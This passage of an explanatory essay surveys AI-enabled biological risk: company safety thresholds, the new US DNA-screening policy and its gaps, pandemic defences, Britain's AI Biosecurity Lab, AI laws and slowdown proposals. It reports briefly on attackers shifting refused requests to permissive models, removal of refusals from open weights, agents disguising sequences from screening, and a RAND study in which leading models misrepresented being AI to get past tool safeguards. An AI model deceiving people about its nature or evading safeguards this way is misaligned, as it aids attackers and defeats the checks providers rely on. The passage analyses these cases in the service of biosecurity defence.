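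The known cases of misuse can't show which kind of model attackers use most, so they don't refute the prediction. Former members of Boko Haram spoke of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all five of Anthropic's biology cases involved Claude. But Anthropic can find misuse of Claude by monitoring its customers, and nobody monitors what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. One of the weapons researchers Anthropic caught, who was based in China, was also running a model on an internal network.

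The reasoning behind the prediction is more persuasive than the record. When Claude rejected requests in the chikungunya case, the intermediary sent them to more permissive models. If other attackers do the same, the risk depends on the least protected model capable enough for the job, and better safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT will not reduce it much once such a model exists.

Developing an unprecedented pathogen would take far more ability than an attack on that scale, and the first models with that ability will probably be closed. Good safeguards matter most in the months before open-weight models match them, because defenders could use that time to prepare.

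### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Zhang describes companies' safety policies as "if-then commitments". If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. Crossing a lower threshold might require the company to restrict some abilities to verified users, and crossing a higher one might rule out a public release.

When a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic calls for real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for people who report flaws, and security against theft of the weights. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's documents, lists all of these for Mythos Preview. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before a model rated High is released. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company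 or if stolen. OpenAI could therefore release GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical cyber rating, but only after deciding that its safeguards were adequate.

Google DeepMind's framework requires a written argument that the risk is acceptable, and senior staff review that argument before a model's general release. The framework also recommends a level of security for the model's weights. None of the three companies needs outside permission to release a model.

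In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic went further and promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes safety plans and regular Risk Reports instead.

Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI advanced, and the world could become less safe. The argument is partly convincing. If a rival were two months behind, a pause by Anthropic alone would delay dangerous capabilities by about two months, and the rival might then release them with weaker safeguards.

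But the new condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when every company is under the most pressure to cut corners. If all the leading companies had the same condition and none had a clear lead, none would have to stop, even if they all thought stopping together would be best. The change also made it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to its word. Before, they could have pointed out that the company was training a model without the safeguards it had promised, but now they would have to argue that its judgement in a Risk Report was unreasonable.

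A company can still pause training without having promised to, and it can decide for itself when to resume. The Harvard Gazette notes that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns.

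## What can governments and society do?

Safeguards on one company's model do little once attackers can get an equally capable model without them. Other defences still work because they control things every attacker needs or limit how far an attack can spread. A capable agent might plan a biological attack without help, but somebody would still have to supply the DNA. People with good masks and clean air are also harder to infect, no matter who designed the disease.

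### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often buy DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company that makes the molecule and ships it. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, screening an order means that the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. This security check works the same way whether a person or an AI agent wrote the sequence.

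Many large DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, who heads one such supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a firm that skips it may win the business. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) carries a June appeal to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, according to Hindustan Times. Their support required little sacrifice from them, since the burden would fall on DNA companies, not AI developers.

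The United States first tied screening to research funding in 2024, through ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties.

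| Who | Duties under the new US policy |
|---|---|
| Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) only from certified suppliers |
| Certified suppliers | Screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years |
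| Makers of benchtop synthesizers | Build machines that refuse any job a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screening systems and suppliers |

An institution that violates the new US rules on synthetic DNA can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The 2024 rules relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Drew Endy considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*.

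### What the new rules leave out

The policy binds only those who take federal money. A supplier that sells only to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take none has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt hopes suppliers will screen everyone anyway, but he also told *Science* that some key terms are vague, and he considers the 50-letter minimum a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back the many already in use. She also noted that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

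NIST has to do most of the work, and quickly, with no guarantee of funding. A future president could also revise the policy, because it is not a law. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would go further. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen their orders and customers, whoever is paying, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover sales to foreign customers too.

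American law cannot bind a supplier that sells only outside the United States. By ChinaTalk's count, China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. ChinaTalk suggests putting screening on the agenda for talks between the two governments, since neither has a strong reason to oppose it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects economic pressure to help, because many foreign suppliers might adopt the same standard everywhere if they had to screen in order to sell to American customers.

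Even widespread screening would miss some dangerous orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a particular dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier would have a 72% chance of stopping it. Reporting such an order therefore matters as much as refusing it, because a customer who is only refused can try another supplier, while a report to the FBI may end the plot.

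AI could also weaken screening. Most systems look for sequences that resemble known threats, so they are less reliable for sequences unlike anything in nature. Disguising a sequence was the agents' weakest task in ABC-Bench, but Monrad and colleagues now think agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers improve them. They are optimistic about better methods but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

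This weakness matters most for extinction risk, because an unprecedented pathogen might match nothing on a list of known ones. Screening protects best against people who want to copy an existing disease. Checks on who is buying and why don't have this limitation.

### Laboratories for hire

An attacker without a laboratory could try to hire one. Contract research organisations run experiments for paying customers, and cloud laboratories let customers run automated equipment over the internet. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, gives cloud laboratories as an example of a business poorly suited to export controls. Those controls developed mainly around goods and technical knowledge that cross a border, but a customer abroad can use a cloud laboratory without receiving any equipment.

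*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends much the same precautions as for DNA suppliers. Laboratories would check the genetic material and the planned procedure, verify the customer, and agree on common standards so that someone they reject cannot go to a competitor. If there are as few cloud laboratories as the title suggests, they should be able to agree fairly easily. Agreement would probably be harder among contract laboratories, which are far more numerous.

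Laboratories' checks on their customers will matter more as agents improve, because an agent could produce a professional website, a tidy research plan and a polite answer to every question. Laboratory staff would learn very little from reading only what the customer sends. They would learn more by looking up the phone number of the customer's supposed employer themselves and asking its biosafety officer about the project.

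Monrad and colleagues say Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract and automated laboratories and is looking for better ways to pass warnings to the police. They add that, as far as they can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, a study for RAND, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards built into biological design tools did not reliably stop today's AI agents. This was largely because several leading models hid or misrepresented the fact that they were AI systems. Nobody should therefore rely on such safeguards without separate checks on the people using the tools.

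### Early warning, masks and vaccines

If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak 30 days sooner means ten fewer doublings, when about a thousandth as many people are infected. Hospitals notice a new disease only when enough people fall ill. Metagenomic sequencing can detect the disease sooner because it reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one suspected germ.

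The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list metagenomics in the National Health Service and a "Biothreats Radar" that combines reports among Britain's successes. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* urges ministers to test wastewater at airports as well, which could reveal diseases travellers don't yet know they have. The equipment is also becoming easier to use. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *Joint Service Program Delivers Genetic Intelligence for the Modern Battlefield* describes a portable system that identifies pathogens in under 30 minutes, can detect previously unknown ones, and suits soldiers without laboratory training.

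A warning helps only if people act on it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, but most countries did little until March.

Masks and clean air work before anyone understands the disease. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne contaminants by 90%. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and that respirators, ventilation and air filters together prevent 70% of those infections. Each person then infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. But factories could not make enough respirators in the first weeks of a pandemic, so governments would have to buy them beforehand, starting with enough for the people who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies. Respirators would also do little against a disease that spreads through water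 or animals.

Vaccines can end a pandemic, but they take time to develop. Britain authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published, and governments have since adopted a "100 Days Mission" to cut this to 100 days. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) records that Britain opened a factory for mRNA vaccines at Harwell in the past year. Even 100 days could be too long. If nothing slowed it, a disease that doubled every three days would spread from one person to more than 8 billion in 99 days (2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion). A real disease would slow as it ran out of people to infect, but other measures would still have to limit its spread until a vaccine arrived.

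### Power, food and refuges

Engineers can prepare the power grid for a cyberattack by keeping spare equipment, practising how to run the grid by hand, and storing offline copies of essential software. In October 2026 Britain announced £130 million for cyber defences that protect critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Food reserves would give people time to respond if deliveries or harvests failed. The world's grain stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's use, and a few countries hold most of them. These stocks could feed people through a long blackout, but if harvests failed for years, people would need other sources of food.

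| Defence | Against global catastrophes and smaller disasters | Against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| DNA and laboratory checks | Strong against copies of known diseases | Weaker, because a new pathogen may match no list |
| Early warning | Reduces infections and deaths | Strong, because it gives isolated places time to close |
| Respirators and clean air | Slow most airborne diseases | Strong, if some groups can use them for long enough |
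| Faster vaccines | Shorten a pandemic | Probably too slow alone against the fastest diseases |
| Hardened infrastructure | Prevents most deaths from a blackout | Mostly indirect, by keeping other defences running |
| Food reserves | Prevent famine for a few months | Useful mainly to refuges that must stay closed |
| Refuges | Protect only a small share of people | Strong against diseases that need human carriers |

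Refuges get little attention in ordinary emergency planning because they save so few people, but they may be the most cost-effective protection against extinction. In 2020, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island states by how well they could preserve civilisation through an extreme pandemic, and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. Such countries could prepare by making more of their own medicines, fuel and spare parts, and by rehearsing how to close their borders within days.

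None of this would help much against mirror bacteria or a huge release of powerful greenhouse gases, which could reach a refuge without any human carrier, so protection against them has to come almost entirely from prevention. Masks and grain also don't protect anyone from a permanent tyranny, though a country that can feed itself is harder to coerce.

### Can defence stay ahead of attack?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known general case for building such defences in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued that technologies differ in whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them, and that society should deliberately speed up the protective ones. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". His examples in biology include better ventilation, early detection and vaccines.

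One response to the spread of dangerous technology is to give some authority the means to watch everybody, a remedy Bostrom considered in his work on the vulnerable world hypothesis. Buterin favors defenses such as good ventilation partly because he fears what such an authority would become. Ventilation protects people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous, and it gives nobody control over anyone else. That makes his approach unusually attractive to people who worry about both engineered pandemics and AI-assisted tyranny.

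Attack may stay cheaper than defense. Buying a $30 respirator for everyone alive would cost $240 billion, far more than any terrorist could spend on a pathogen. Defenders also have to protect every country, while an attacker can start with the least prepared one. ChinaTalk notes that a biosecurity system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one capable attacker finds the gap. Some defensive research also helps attackers, because the knowledge used to develop a vaccine may also show how a virus could evade it.

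The objection is strong for pandemics in general. But Covid-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so spending $240 billion on defense could be worthwhile even if the attacker spent almost nothing.

The attacker's advantage partly reverses when the goal is extinction. One gap is enough to start a pandemic, but someone who wants to kill everyone has to reach every group of people, and defenders succeed if a single viable community survives and is free to rebuild. It may therefore remain easier to cause a global catastrophe than to prevent one, but harder to cause extinction than to prevent it. Self-spreading harms that need no human carrier are again the exception.

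### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 Britain announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an institution that would use AI for biological defence. The government calls it the first dedicated organisation of its kind in the world. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* lists its first two tasks as detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

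| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, plus model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly access to its leading models |
| Basecamp Research | Its biological AI models and expertise |

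The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, according to the government announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will work with the health, animal health and defence science agencies, and with the medicines regulator on how to assess AI-designed drugs. The lab is part of a wider £165 million programme, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CNA says £65 million of that will go to developing countermeasures against pathogens.

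Up to two-thirds of the lab's £300 million is help from two AI companies, mostly credits for their own products. Credits can pay for an AI search through millions of possible drugs, but not for clinical trials or a vaccine factory. They probably also cost the companies less than their stated value. The arrangement usefully gives the lab early access to the models most likely to help an attacker, but it could make the lab's scientists slower to criticise the two companies.

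Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have started a similar programme on "bioresilience" with more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. *Our Picks* also lists an event on tracing biological attacks to their source. Reliable tracing would deter states, which have something to lose, much more than people who expect to die.

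### What the law requires of AI developers

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Article 55 requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to assess and reduce the dangers their models pose, including making weapons easier to develop. They must also test the models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A general-purpose model falls into this group automatically if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

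The Act may not cover the specialised models that worry many biologists. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a protein design tool whose smallest version anyone can download. Training ESM3 took about 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the automatic threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below this threshold as a systemic risk, and the Act mentions biological sequences among the things it should consider. But the model must first count as general-purpose, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that this requires it to generate language, which ESM3 doesn't do in the ordinary sense.

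Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, though the guidelines are not binding and a court could decide otherwise. It is less clear whether the gap is dangerous. They cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk, and they acknowledge that their own judgement of which steps ESM3 could make easier is subjective.

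California's SB 53 relies mainly on transparency. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines to include harms far smaller than existential ones, and to protect employees who report dangers. Developers must tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will require them to report such incidents within 72 hours.

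The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CNA puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, so $1 million is less than 0.01% of that. The publicity might hurt more than the fine. None of the laws in California, New York or the EU requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

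In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it morally binding. An outside auditor could still help, because readers now have to take most of the companies' conclusions about biological weapons on trust.

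All these measures are poorly suited to agents because they place most duties on the company that trained a model, but a customer can connect that model to a second company's design tool and a third company's laboratory. Each company might meet its own obligations without anyone assessing the combination. A law could close part of this gap by requiring companies that let agents order laboratory work or spend money to keep records and verify who is responsible for each agent.

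Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. SB 53 covers developers who publish a sufficiently large model, and the AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork but not from its duties on systemic risk. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't see the incidents it would need to report. Someone who alters the model to remove its refusals also has far less than the $500 million in annual revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin.

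### Slowing down until the defences are ready

Agents improve in months, so they can outpace defences that take years to build. The new American screening policy takes full effect about 11 months after the White House issued it. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about eightfold in that time. Possible responses include building defences faster and slowing the development of AI.

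In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would take the same step.

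The first step is the easiest because a company can take it alone, but evaluators' findings won't slow development unless someone acts on them. The main reason companies give for not stopping is that their rivals would continue. Coordination would address this, but it could also break competition law, since an agreement between the largest firms to delay their products looks much like a cartel. Governments would probably have to permit it explicitly. The third step matters because a slowdown confined to American companies would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

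In a 2025 essay, Buterin suggested making a slowdown enforceable through AI chips that would work only while they received regular authorisation from several international bodies. In an emergency, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. This would affect open-weight models as well as closed ones, if they ran on such chips. It would not affect chips people already own, and the international bodies would themselves hold a great deal of power.

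Political support for a slowdown is weak. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has implied that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, and Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

If only the leading companies paused, open-weight developers could catch up with them, and defenders would lose some of the time they now have to prepare. But many open-weight developers learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' answers, so a pause would probably slow them too. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

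Then there are the lost benefits. Suppose AI would eventually save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a six-month pause delayed all of that by six months. The pause would cost 500,000 lives. To save as many on average, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by

500,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000625,

or about 1 in 16,000. That looks like a low bar, and it would be lower still for anyone who also counts future generations. But the figures are invented, and no one can show that a six-month pause would reduce the risk by 1 in 16,000 or at all. A pause that people spent waiting would mostly postpone the danger.

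A narrow delay with a stated purpose is easier to justify than a general pause. Companies could hold back expert-level virology abilities, or agents that can run a laboratory project alone, while they continued to improve translation, programming and most of medicine. They could also name the defences they were waiting for, such as verified screening at most DNA suppliers or enough respirators for essential workers. A narrow delay would lead to far fewer deaths than a general pause, and outsiders could check whether the reason for it still applied.
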